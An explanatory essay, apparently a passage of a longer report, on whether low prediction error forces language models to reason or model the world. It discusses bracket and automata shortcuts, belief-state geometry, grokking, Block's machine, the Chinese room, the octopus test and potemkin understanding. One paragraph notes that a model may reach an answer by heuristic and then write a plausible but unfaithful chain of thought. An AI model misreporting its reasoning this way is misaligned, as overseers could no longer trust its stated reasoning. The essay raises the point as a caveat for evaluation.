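The column rule for addition solves most ten-digit sums but fails on all those with long carries. Whether it solves the tail depends on whether the user cares about average accuracy or about getting every sum right.

Random sampling alone can't settle this. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a million cases, researchers would need to test about three million randomly chosen cases without seeing a failure. Even then, the result would only cover the kinds of case they had sampled from. An average score can also stay high while a model fails on nearly all rare cases. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) argue that current evaluation practices hide how models behave in the tail and make it harder to hold anyone responsible for rare but serious failures.

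Driverless cars show how a system can be useful without solving the whole tail. By late 2026, Waymo was carrying paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. Engineers had made the tail smaller by restricting the service to areas they had mapped, and a car that meets something confusing can stop or ask remote staff for guidance. The service counts against the claim that cars need human-like common sense to drive on public roads, but it doesn't show that the cars have it. Fatal accidents are also too rare for a short trial to measure their rate. Levesque puts American traffic deaths at about 36,000 a year, and Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, so there is roughly one death per 80 million miles. A fleet would have to drive some 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was lower.

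The critics' premise is most plausible for new kinds of problem, where stored cases don't help and a rule that fits familiar problems may fail because the structure has changed. Critics can also argue that a new combination becomes a new kind of problem once every available shortcut fails, as the column rule does with a long carry. If a shortcut works for a combination, a model may succeed without reasoning.

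However, a kind of problem that never appears in the training text adds nothing to the training loss, so gradient descent can't reduce the error on it directly. A model could solve it only by using what it had learned from other problems. The critics are therefore most likely to be right that reasoning is necessary for these unseen kinds of problem, but training to predict text also gives the least direct reason to expect a model to reason about them.

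## Whether low prediction error dictates what a model learns

Premise 4 of the argument from hard cases is that only reasoning and modelling the world can reduce the error on the hard parts of text. If so, a low enough error would force a model to do both. A small example shows that "force" can mean at least three things.

Suppose the training text consists of strings of brackets in which every opening bracket has a closing partner, such as (()()). The depth at any point is the number of brackets still open. A good predictor needs the depth, because a string can end only at depth 0 and a closing bracket can come only at a greater depth. One program keeps a counter, adding 1 for each opening bracket and subtracting 1 for each closing one. Another uses a table with one row for each depth from 0 to 5, moving down a row for each opening bracket and up a row for each closing one. The table has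 no row for depth 6, so an opening bracket at depth 5 leaves the program in row 5.

The two programs make identical predictions on every string that stays within depth 5. But after six opening brackets and five closing ones, the table is back in row 0 and gives almost no probability to another closing bracket, although one bracket is still open. If the training text contains no strings this deep, both programs have the lowest possible loss. If one string in a million is this deep, and the table gives the last bracket a probability of 1/1,024, its average loss is 0.00001 bits per string higher.

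The claim that low loss forces a predictor to count brackets could therefore mean that:

- every predictor with a low enough loss counts brackets;
- the simplest predictor with a loss that low counts brackets;
- the predictor that training produces counts brackets.

The table is a counterexample to the claim about every predictor, at least for shallow text. It doesn't show which program is simpler, since a counter takes about as long to describe as a table with six rows but is much shorter than one with 600. It also doesn't show which program gradient descent would find, because that depends on the network and the training method as well as the loss. Sutskever's remarks about predicting well are closest to the claim about every predictor, while Gwern's argument about competing sub-models concerns simplicity. For the argument to apply to real language models, only the claim about training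 has to be true.

Low loss does require even the table to distinguish depths 0 to 5, because each depth gives different probabilities for the rest of the string.

### What the best predictor must keep track of

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) quote Sutskever's claim that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality behind it. They call this intuition natural but not formal, and make it precise for simple random processes.

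One of their examples is a machine that moves through three hidden states in a fixed cycle. It outputs 0 in one state, 1 in the next and a random digit in the third. An observer who sees only the digits can't be sure which state the machine is in, but can give each state a probability. This set of probabilities is a belief state. After each digit, the observer updates it:

new belief in state *j* = Σᵢ (old belief in *i*) × (probability that *i* outputs the digit and moves to *j*) / (total probability of the digit)

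An observer who starts with equal probabilities for the machine's states and sees 0 and then 1 knows that a random digit comes next. One who sees 1 and then 0 gives equal probability to the states that output 0 and 1. Both observers therefore give even odds of 0 or 1 for the next digit. But the first knows that the two digits after it will be 0 and 1, while the second has to see the next digit to learn the machine's position. A predictor that treated the two cases as the same would have a higher loss one digit later.

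Earlier theoretical work had proved more generally that a network that passes a fixed memory from one token to the next can predict as well as possible only if the memory differs between any two histories that lead to different futures. The implication for transformers is less clear because they can look back at earlier tokens, so Shai and colleagues tested it by experiment.

The researchers trained a small transformer on the output of a process with three hidden states and three tokens. A belief state assigns a probability to each hidden state, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about one state. For this process, the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller scales. The researchers fitted a linear map from the network's 64 internal numbers to the belief states, and the fractal appeared in the map's outputs. It sharpened gradually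 during training. A map fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the pattern collapsed to a single point.

In a second process, two random digits precede a third that depends on both. This process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same odds for the next token. The network still represented these states differently. Distances between its internal representations matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) much more closely than distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The information that distinguished the states was spread over several layers, and the final layer alone did not contain it.

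Shai and colleagues also mention a transformer built by hand to predict the second process perfectly. A linear map can't recover the belief states from it, so the lowest possible loss doesn't require the geometry that training produced. The researchers didn't test whether the networks update their beliefs by the formula above.

The theory has two further limits when applied to language. First, infinitely many hidden machines can produce the same output, and a predictor needs only the distinctions that affect that output. If two different situations always lead people to write the same words, a model can reach low loss without representing the difference. Second, the theory describes optimal prediction, and the processes had three to five hidden states. Belief states for natural language would have far more dimensions than a transformer can hold, so a real model would have to compress them,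 and nobody knows which distinctions it would discard.

### A theorem about agents

A 2025 theorem seems to offer a more direct route from ability to world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent in an environment with a finite number of states, where each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent receives goals, which may consist of many sub-goals in sequence. It must reach every goal of up to *n* sub-goals at least 1 − *δ* times as often as the best possible agent would. Anyone who can query the agent can then work out each transition probability *P* from its choices, with an error of at most:

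√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

The proof uses choices between two goals. Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door 30% of the time. With its first action, the robot has to commit to a goal for the next 100 pushes, either that the door opens at most *k* times or that it opens more often. A competent robot picks the more likely outcome, so it picks "more than 20" when *k* is 20 and "at most 40" when *k* is 40. An experimenter can vary *k* to find where the robot switches, which is near 30, and use that to estimate how often a push opens the door. With *δ* at 0.1, the estimate is within about 5 percentage points of the truth.

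The theorem holds regardless of how the agent works internally. In a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate transition probabilities even from agents that failed completely at some goals. Rare transitions are an exception, since an imperfect agent may never need to learn them.

The proof assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment and does not act at random. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) removes both assumptions. Oddly, the extended result covers even environments where every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the agent must know about the hidden states only because the goals mention them. If the goals mention only what the agent observes, the agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

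This is why the theorem doesn't apply to text prediction. A model's loss depends only on tokens, which are the model's observations, and during pretraining the model doesn't pursue goals or act on anything. We could treat the text itself as the environment, but then the theorem would add nothing, since a next-token predictor already gives the probability of each next token. We still wouldn't know whether it also models the events behind the text. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent optimal only for goals it can reach with its next action need not encode any transition probabilities.

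An assistant that has learned to complete long tasks through reinforcement learning is closer to the agent in the theorem. But the theorem would apply only to the extent that the assistant succeeded at a wide range of goals, and it shows only that the information is present, not that the assistant uses it to plan.

### Models with the same loss and different abilities

If low loss determined what a model learns, models with equal loss would be equally useful for other tasks. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) tested this with artificial text whose true probabilities the researchers could calculate, so they knew the entropy floor exactly. Their models predicted a hidden word from the words on both sides. The researchers then trained probes to read parts of a sentence's grammatical structure from the models' internal activity.

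The researchers compared an ordinary transformer with one trained to be bad at the probing tasks while keeping its loss low. They also calculated how well a probe would do on a hypothetical lookup table that stored only the exact probability of every word.

| Model | Loss (floor: 3.196) | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Transformer trained to do badly | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
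| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table had the lowest loss and the least useful representation. Training would not produce such a table, so it counts only against the claim that every predictor with low loss has a useful representation. The ordinary transformer is evidence about what training finds, and its representation was more useful than its loss required. Larger models were also 2 to 7 percentage points more accurate than smaller ones with the same loss, and accuracy kept rising after the loss had stopped falling.

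Liu, Xie and colleagues attribute this to flatness. A solution is flat if small changes to the parameters hardly raise the loss. Each batch of text is a random sample, so the updates keep shifting the parameters slightly even after the loss has reached its minimum. The researchers prove that these shifts gradually move the parameters towards flatter solutions.

They also prove a result for strings of brackets that resembles the contrast between the counter and the table. A one-layer network can fill in a hidden bracket by comparing the numbers of opening and closing brackets, which takes two internal units. It can also do so with many units that have random weights, tuned so that their errors cancel out on the training strings. The flattest solution is the one that compares the two numbers, and it also gives the right difference between them for strings that break the rules of the language.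 This is some of the best support for the idea that training favours general procedures. But the theorem covers a very small network that has already reached the lowest possible loss, which no language model has done on real text.

### Shortcuts that work on familiar inputs

In training, a network can also learn only part of a procedure that is correct in principle. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies automata, machines that move between a fixed number of states as they read symbols. A simple one reads 0s and 1s and tracks whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. The obvious method takes one step per symbol, or 100 steps for 100 symbols, but a transformer may have only a dozen layers.

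The researchers prove that much shallower methods always exist. A network can combine the effects of neighbouring symbols in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which takes about seven rounds for 100 symbols. One layer is enough to tell whether the number of 1s is odd or even, because attention can add up the 1s at once and the rest of the layer can look up whether the total is odd.

The researchers trained transformers of up to 16 layers on 19 automata. The best runs reached over 99% accuracy on new sequences of 100 symbols. The models were trained on at most a million of the more than 10³⁰ possible sequences, so they could not have memorised the answers. Accuracy fell when the researchers changed the share of 1s or made the sequences longer. If 0 and 1 are equally likely, fewer than one in a billion sequences of 100 symbols contain 80 or more 1s. A network that had learned from examples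 which totals of 1s are odd would therefore have had no training examples with those totals.

This network is like the table without a row for depth 6. Its loss on the training distribution is close to the minimum, and it makes mistakes where they add almost nothing to that loss. When the transformer had to write down the state after every symbol and attend mostly to recent text, it learned the step-by-step method and stayed accurate on longer sequences.

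### What a transformer can compute before it writes

Some problems, such as tracking five cups through a long series of shuffles, may have no shallow method. A transformer has the same number of layers for every token, however many shuffles there are. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that nearly all known results place transformers that write no intermediate steps within TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable number of components can solve for inputs of any length. Most theorists believe that tracking the cups lies outside TC⁰, though nobody has proved this.

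A model can get past this limit by writing out its steps. It can write down the position of the cups after each shuffle and continue from there, using the text as its memory. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that the gain depends on the number of steps. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can simulate any machine with a fixed number of states, including one that follows the cups. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) extends this to any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable (polynomial) time, given enough steps.

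These results show what a transformer could do with some setting of its parameters. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that the results don't show that a transformer can learn to use its steps well. The limit without written steps is also less severe than it sounds. By combining shuffles in pairs, a network could follow a million of them in about 20 rounds, and large models have more layers than that.

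Still, the results weaken premise 4 for text that gives an answer without the working. When a passage reports the outcome of a long calculation, the model has to predict it with the layers it has. If it has too few for the full calculation, it can reduce the error only by using heuristics, and more training on such passages won't replace them with the full calculation.

### When training misses an easy plan

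A model can fail to learn an easy procedure even when that procedure would lower its prediction error. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a simple planning task to show this. The model receives a list of links that form a star, with several arms leading out from a central start, and a goal at the end of one arm. It has to write out the path from start to goal. Only the first step is difficult, because the model must know which arm leads to the goal. It could find that arm by tracing the links backwards from the goal.

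During training, the model is given the correct earlier steps when it predicts each step. Every step after the first is easy, because only one link leads outwards from the previous point. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's reactions. Suppose five arms of five points each meet at a central point. A model that guesses among all 26 points has a loss of about 23.5 bits on the path. The cheat reduces the loss to 2.3 bits, all on the first step, where the model has to guess among the five arms. The loss is 90% lower, but the model still picks the right path only one time in five.

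Both a transformer and Mamba, a different type of network, failed in this way on new graphs of the same kind. This result is evidence against premise 3, that training keeps reducing the error in the hard places. It doesn't show that a perfect predictor could do without planning, because the loss on the first step is still high and avoidable. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) explains that the first step alone gives too weak a training signal. The later steps could have taught the model to follow an arm from end to end, but the cheat already makes them easy to predict.

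In some settings, the model learned the task when it had to predict several steps at once without seeing the correct earlier ones. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that this did not work consistently, and calls it a conjecture that the same problem affects more complex planning. Ordinary text is also more varied than these graphs. It contains problems of different lengths, some with their working written out, and a model may learn to look ahead on the easier ones first.

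There is direct evidence that next-token training can teach a model features that don't help it predict the next token. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trace how this happens. When a model predicts a later token, it attends to what it computed at earlier positions, so training on the later token's error also changes those earlier computations. They call this pre-caching. The model also uses the same parameters at every position, so a feature that is useful at one position appears at others where it isn't needed.

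To measure the effect of pre-caching, Rofin and colleagues trained small models on children's stories and blocked corrections from later tokens to earlier positions. This raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29. Probes could still read parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well, so the models could learn simple grammar without pre-caching. A feature that tracked how far the story had progressed depended more on pre-caching. In networks that predict moves in the board game Othello, the same two mechanisms explained why the models represent squares that don't affect the next move, though less accurately than squares that do.

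Pre-caching need not involve planning. In Google's language model Gemma 2, the features that most influenced later tokens relative to the next one often concerned code and other formal structure. But these features contributed less than others to predicting several tokens ahead. Rofin and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to look ahead comes mostly from an overlap between what is useful now and what will be useful later.

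### Whether training finds the simplest solution

To say that the simplest good predictor reasons, we need a measure of simplicity that allows for limited computing power. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) propose one in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. Among all the programs that run within a given time limit, they pick the one that minimises this sum:

length of the program + bits needed to encode the data using its predictions

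The length of the winning program is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure that a predictor with limited time can usefully extract. The remaining bits count as randomness for that predictor, even if one with unlimited time could predict them. In Yudkowsky's list of primes, for example, a program that can't find the factors in time has to treat them as random.

In the bracket example, suppose adding a row for depth 6 makes the program 20 bits longer and saves 0.00001 bits per string. The row is worth adding once there are more than two million strings. With more text and deeper strings, more rows become worth adding, until a counter is shorter than the table. More data therefore makes the general procedure the simplest choice, provided the data contains enough cases that need it.

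Limited time can also make the best program more complicated than the process behind the data. The rules of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off, take only a few lines to write. A predictor without time to apply the rules thousands of times would do better with stored facts about the shapes they produce. It would have learned something real about that world without reproducing the rules. But epiplexity also counts any fact that comes up often enough to be worth storing, so a high value doesn't necessarily indicate reasoning. Epiplexity also describes the best program, which gradient descent may not find.

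In at least one case, training moves a model from memorising examples to using a compact procedure. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on part of a table of results in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. On one task, a network got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 updates but took almost a million to do well on the rest of the table. They called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

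Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one such network had learned in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. The network added numbers modulo 113, and its training set contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It turned each number into an angle, represented by a sine and a cosine, and combined them with the standard trigonometric identities to get the angle of the sum. It then gave each possible answer *c* to *a* + *b* a score based on:

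Σₖ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

Every cosine is at its maximum when *c* is the right answer. For a wrong answer, the cosines usually differ from one another, so the right answer gets the highest total. The network used only a few values of *k*.

The network learned more gradually than its test scores suggested. It first memorised the training pairs, then built up the trigonometric method while the memorised answers were still in place. Its accuracy on new pairs jumped only when the memorised answers disappeared. Memorisation had already brought the loss on the training pairs close to zero, so the loss alone did not require the new method. Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that developers add to the loss, favoured the trigonometric method because it could fit the same pairs with smaller parameters.

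This is close to the competition between sub-models that Gwern imagined, and it shows that gradient descent can find a real algorithm that nobody specified. But the network learned one task with an exact rule, and it trained on the same few thousand examples many thousands of times. A language model trains on most passages once or a few times, and most of its text follows no such rule.

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) doubt that good performance usually comes with such tidy internals. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* compares pairs of small networks that draw the same picture by calculating the colour of each point from its position. One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained the other by gradient descent to copy the bred picture. In the bred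 network for a picture of a skull, changing one parameter could open or close the mouth. In the trained network, similar changes distorted the picture in ways that made no sense for a face.

They call the trained network's internals fractured and entangled because it stored one idea, such as the symmetry of the face, in several unconnected pieces and mixed unrelated ideas together. They hypothesize that large models may have the same problem, which would make them less creative and less reliable on unfamiliar inputs without raising their loss. But each trained network had only one picture to copy, so it gained nothing from representing a mouth that could move, whereas a language model reads about a great many faces. By contrast, the small transformers that Shai and colleagues trained arranged their belief states more neatly than the loss required.

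## What would count as genuine reasoning, understanding or a world model

A model's loss depends only on the probabilities it gives to tokens, so other evidence has to show whether the model reasons or models the world. People who disagree about this evidence are often applying different standards:

- Behaviour: the system gives right answers across a wide range of cases, including unfamiliar ones.
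- Mechanism: the system reaches its answers by the right kind of internal process.
- Grounding: the system's words and internal states have a connection to the things they are supposed to be about.

A system can meet one of these standards and fail another, as three well-known thought experiments show.

### Block's machine and the size of its memory

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagines a machine that can pass an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart. Its programmers list every conversation that someone could type in an hour and keep those in which one side's replies are sensible. Each time the judge sends a message, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one at random and sends its next line.

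The machine has a sensible reply to anything the judge could type, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun beforehand. He compares the machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, though he accepts that Martians whose minds worked quite differently from ours could be intelligent. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows its lack of intelligence.

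Block estimates that there are about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Even if the machine stored only one reply to each possible remark, and the judge typed half the sentences, it would need about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches. Block accepts this because he wants to refute a definition of intelligence, and for that the machine only has to be logically possible.

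The size of Block's machine matters a lot if the question is what a compact model must contain. No real model could store that many conversations, or a table of every possible context. A model that replied sensibly to everything would have to use patterns that many conversations share, so it couldn't work the way Block's machine does.

But those patterns aren't necessarily reasoning. Block suggests that a machine meant only to match most people could combine a fairly small store of conversations with the tricks of ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's program that imitated a psychiatrist. If a user typed "My father is afraid of everybody", ELIZA picked out the word "father" and returned a question about what else came to mind about him. Block points out that the machine wouldn't have to be perfect, because people misread sentences and get bored.

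Block also doubts that a compact program with perfect behaviour would have to be intelligent. He imagines a computer that calculates the path of every particle in someone's body and types whatever that person would type. Its program wouldn't need to grow as the conversation got longer. Block thinks it would be calculating particle paths and not doing philosophy. This example is less convincing than the one about stored conversations, because the simulation would reproduce every step in the person's brain, including those that make up the person's reasoning.

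### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that even the right process is not enough for understanding. In his thought experiment, someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows rules from books to answer questions written in Chinese. To people outside, the answers seem to come from a Chinese speaker. Searle held that the person in the room doesn't understand any of the conversation, and that a computer following the same rules wouldn't either. The rules can be however sophisticated we like, so his argument applies to any program, not just one that looks up stored replies.

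A common reply is that the person is only one part of the system, and that the room as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the books, do all the work in their head and still not know what the symbols meant. His critics say that the person's brain would then be running a second system that does understand.

No experiment on a language model could settle this dispute, because Searle could treat any mechanism researchers found as one more set of rules. But his argument has little bearing on whether a model reasons. If the rules describe long division, a person who follows them is really doing long division, even if they don't know what the numbers refer to.

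### The octopus and the coconut

Searle assumed that rules could produce perfect answers, but Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, predict that a system trained only on text would eventually give bad ones. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what speakers want to convey. To understand an expression is to work out the intent behind it. They argue that a model can't learn this relation from any amount of text, because text contains only the expressions.

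In their thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict one speaker's replies, although it has never seen anything the messages describe. It then cuts the cable and starts sending replies itself. It handles small talk well. When the other speaker sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus gets by with "Cool idea, great job!" because that reply followed similar messages before. Then she writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, and the octopus has nothing useful to send.

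The story makes one claim about behaviour and another about grounding. The behavioural claim is that the octopus will fail when someone asks about something new. Bender and Koller tried the bear message on GPT-2, which produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Current assistants give usable advice, which counts against the prediction, though they were trained on far more text about bears than the octopus has seen, and on more than raw text. Bender and Koller also write that without learning meaning, the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. Like Gwern, they leave little room between memorising and understanding, but they conclude that a model trained on text can't keep up, while Gwern concludes that a model which keeps up must understand.

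The grounding claim is that the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut from other objects. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, accept this but deny that meaning depends on being able to pick out objects. People understand "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" without being able to point to either. They would also recognise a postage stamp made of glass, or one that intelligent ants made from scent, because they know that a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter to have it delivered. On this view, a word's meaning comes mostly from its conceptual role, which is how the concept relates to other concepts, and being able to point to examples is optional. Text carries a lot of information about these relations because people's concepts shaped what they wrote.

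Some evidence suggests that models trained on text recover much of the structure of colour space and can match it to real colours after a few examples. An octopus that saw a few of the objects mentioned in the messages might therefore be able to work out many of the rest. But it would still need some contact with the world, and *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even theories that define meaning by inference require some interaction with the world.

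Another reply is that speakers can inherit a word's reference from their community. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this argument to Mandelkern and Linzen, and gives the example of people referring to the mathematician Peano without having met him. A model trained on what people wrote might refer to him in the same way. In a 2022 survey cited in the paper, about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

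New Savanna's *How far can next-token prediction take us* (2024) makes a related objection to Sutskever's claim that good prediction requires understanding the reality behind the text. It argues that text reflects people's ideas about the world, so a model can learn those ideas but has no access to the world itself. This is a good reason to expect models to repeat errors that nearly all writers share. But where people's ideas are accurate, a model that learned them would also have learned something accurate about the world.

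### What text alone can reveal

Bender and Koller also imagined a model that reads all the Java code on GitHub without ever seeing a program run, and then has to run one. Critics pointed out that code often contains assertions such as `assert x == 3`, which show that two expressions should have the same value. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) examines mathematically how much a learner could work out from such assertions if it could ask whether any two expressions were equal in any context.

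If every expression has the same value wherever it appears, as in arithmetic, the learner can work out which expressions are equivalent. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and represents each expression by the first string equal to it, so "2+2", "1+3" and "4" share one representation. This recovers the relations among the expressions, but not what any of them stands for.

The method can fail when values depend on context. In the researchers' counterexample, each program contains a number *n* and prints whether it is less than a hidden number *M*. Suppose the learner has tried values of *n* up to 1,000 and *M* was always larger. *M* could be 1,001 or infinite, and the learner would represent the program the same way in both cases. Asking more questions only moves the problem to larger numbers, so no learner that stops after a finite number of questions can get the meaning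 right for every possible *M*.

This tells us less about text than it seems to. Someone who ran the programs and saw what they printed would get the same information, so the difficulty comes from having a finite number of examples rather than from a lack of contact with the world. The standard of success also allows no mistakes. If *M* were at most a million, about 20 well-chosen questions would find it. Merrill and colleagues say they have proved nothing about natural languages, though they expect similar limits there. The meaning of a word like "that", for example, can depend on surroundings the text never mentions.

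### Grades of world model

A world model is a system's representation of the state of a situation and how it changes, which the system uses to produce its output. Evidence for a world model can be weaker or stronger. Suppose a language model reads that Maria locks her front door, puts her only key in a blue box and leaves the box on a train.

- Decodable state: a probe can read from the model's internal activity that the key is in the box.
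- State that the model uses: if researchers change this activity to represent the key as being in Maria's pocket, the model's continuation changes to match.
- State with correct dynamics: when the train leaves for Madrid, the representation of the key's location changes too, and it stays right through further moves.
- State that transfers to new tasks: the model can use the same representation for a task that played no part in its training, such as planning how Maria could get the key back.

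Being able to decode a state from a network is the weakest evidence of a world model, because a network can contain information that doesn't affect its output. This could be true of the belief states that Shai and colleagues decoded from small transformers. A model can also use a state but update it wrongly. For example, it might lose track of a key's location after the key is moved a third time. A state meets the full definition of a world model only if the model both uses it and updates it correctly, and how well it transfers to new situations shows how general it is.

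Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, apply a similar test to single concepts. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages, and responded most strongly only when the bridge was present. When the researchers forced the pattern to ten times its usual maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the bridge. The pattern therefore affects what Claude writes, although such an extreme setting is weaker evidence of what the pattern does in normal use.

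Beckmann and Queloz divide understanding into three tiers. Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of one thing, as the bridge pattern does. State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, such as the bridge's location, and can include tracking changes. Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with one rule, like the trigonometric method that small networks learned for modular addition. A stored fact about the bridge would count as state-of-the-world understanding but not as a world model as defined here, because it doesn't include how the situation changes.

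They recommend asking which mechanisms produce a particular answer instead of whether language models understand in general, because a single model can use stored phrases for one task and a general rule for another. This makes sense given that most of the evidence concerns one task at a time. But they assume that understanding consists of grasping connections. Someone who thinks it also requires contact with things could accept all their evidence and still reject their conclusion.

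They also cite an argument that training can give an internal state the function of representing something. If training shaped a pattern because it tracked the Golden Gate Bridge, then the pattern makes an error when it responds to a different bridge, which would provide a kind of grounding. But training rewarded the pattern for helping to predict text, so its function might only be to track what people write about the bridge.

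### Reasoning, recall and heuristics

A model could answer the puzzle "Anna is older than Ben, and Ben is older than Carl. Who is the oldest?" by recalling the answer from a copy in its training text. It could also name whoever comes first, a heuristic that works for any names as long as the sentence keeps this order. Or it could reason by combining the two comparisons. If the puzzle instead begins "Ben is older than Carl, and Anna is older than Ben", the heuristic gives Ben, while reasoning still gives Anna.

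Reasoning in this sense has to meet standards of both behaviour and mechanism. The answers must stay right when the particulars change, and the intermediate steps must produce those answers. A written chain of thought doesn't guarantee that its steps produced the answer, because a model could reach the answer by a heuristic and then write a plausible justification. Grounding isn't necessary, since the puzzle works just as well with invented names for invented objects.

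People don't fully meet this standard. They find it much easier to check whether bar customers are following a drinking-age rule than to check a rule about letters and numbers with the same logical form. Piantadosi and Hill note that larger language models increasingly show the same tendency to let a problem's content affect formal reasoning. We still say that people can reason, though they rely on heuristics for some problems, and the same description can apply to a model. To show that a model falls short of human reasoning, researchers need to give people the same altered problems.

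Learning by predicting tokens doesn't settle whether a model reasons, either. Astral Codex Ten points out that evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, yet someone solving a mathematical problem isn't thinking about those goals. Likewise, knowing that a model was trained to predict doesn't establish what process it uses. This answers the claim that a predictor can't reason, but it doesn't show that any particular model does.

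### Potemkin understanding

Exams work for people because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. Someone who can define a haiku can usually recognise one, so an examiner doesn't have to test them on every poem. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, call a set of questions about a concept a keystone if only people who understand the concept would answer all of them correctly. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers the keystone questions correctly but gets the concept wrong on other questions. The term comes from Potemkin villages, which were only fake fronts.

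The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94% of the definitions were correct. When asked to use the concepts they had defined correctly, the models failed 40% of the time at both producing examples and editing them. They were wrong about 28% of the time when deciding whether something was an example, compared with 50% for guessing. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that the word didn't rhyme.

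In another test, each model judged examples it had produced. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, while o3-mini, a model trained to write out its reasoning, did so less than 2% of the time. Inconsistency as frequent as GPT-4o's is good evidence that a correct definition doesn't show the same thing in a model as it does in a person. It also fits Beckmann and Queloz's view that one model can contain several mechanisms, since the mechanism that produces a definition may play no part in applying it.

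One objection is that giving a single correct definition is too easy a test of understanding. Mancoridis and colleagues checked this by also requiring models to judge several examples correctly, and found that the models which passed did only modestly better on further questions. A second objection is that people might fail the same tasks. Their answer to this is weaker. They give examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they report no human scores, and plenty of people can define a Shakespearean sonnet but couldn't write one in correct metre. The models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so the error rates don't describe current systems.

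### What each kind of experiment can settle

Experiments on trained models bear mostly on behaviour and mechanism.

| Experiment | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Using a probe to look for a state, such as the positions on a game board | Mechanism: whether the state is decodable | Whether the model uses the state |
| Changing the state and observing the output | Mechanism: whether the model uses the state | Whether the state changes correctly in unfamiliar situations |
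| Checking for consistency and performance on new tasks | Behaviour: whether the model acts as if it has correct dynamics that transfer | Which internal process is responsible |
| Altering familiar problems or setting new ones | Behaviour: whether recall or a particular heuristic explains the answers | Whether a better heuristic explains them |
| Tracing how a model reaches an answer | Mechanism: which steps produced that answer | Whether the model uses the same steps elsewhere |
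| Comparing models before and after post-training | Behaviour: which stage of training improved the answers | Whether the improvement came from reasoning |

These experiments can only partly address grounding, by checking whether the relations among a model's internal states match the relations among the things those states are supposed to represent. Piantadosi and Hill would count a good match as most of what meaning requires, while Bender and Koller would count it as only a reflection of meaning, because the model would still have no way to connect its words to those things.

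## World models found inside trained networks

The clearest evidence that prediction can produce a world model comes from small networks trained on records of board games. In a game, the "world" is just the board, so researchers know what state a network should represent and can check whether it does.

### Probes and interventions

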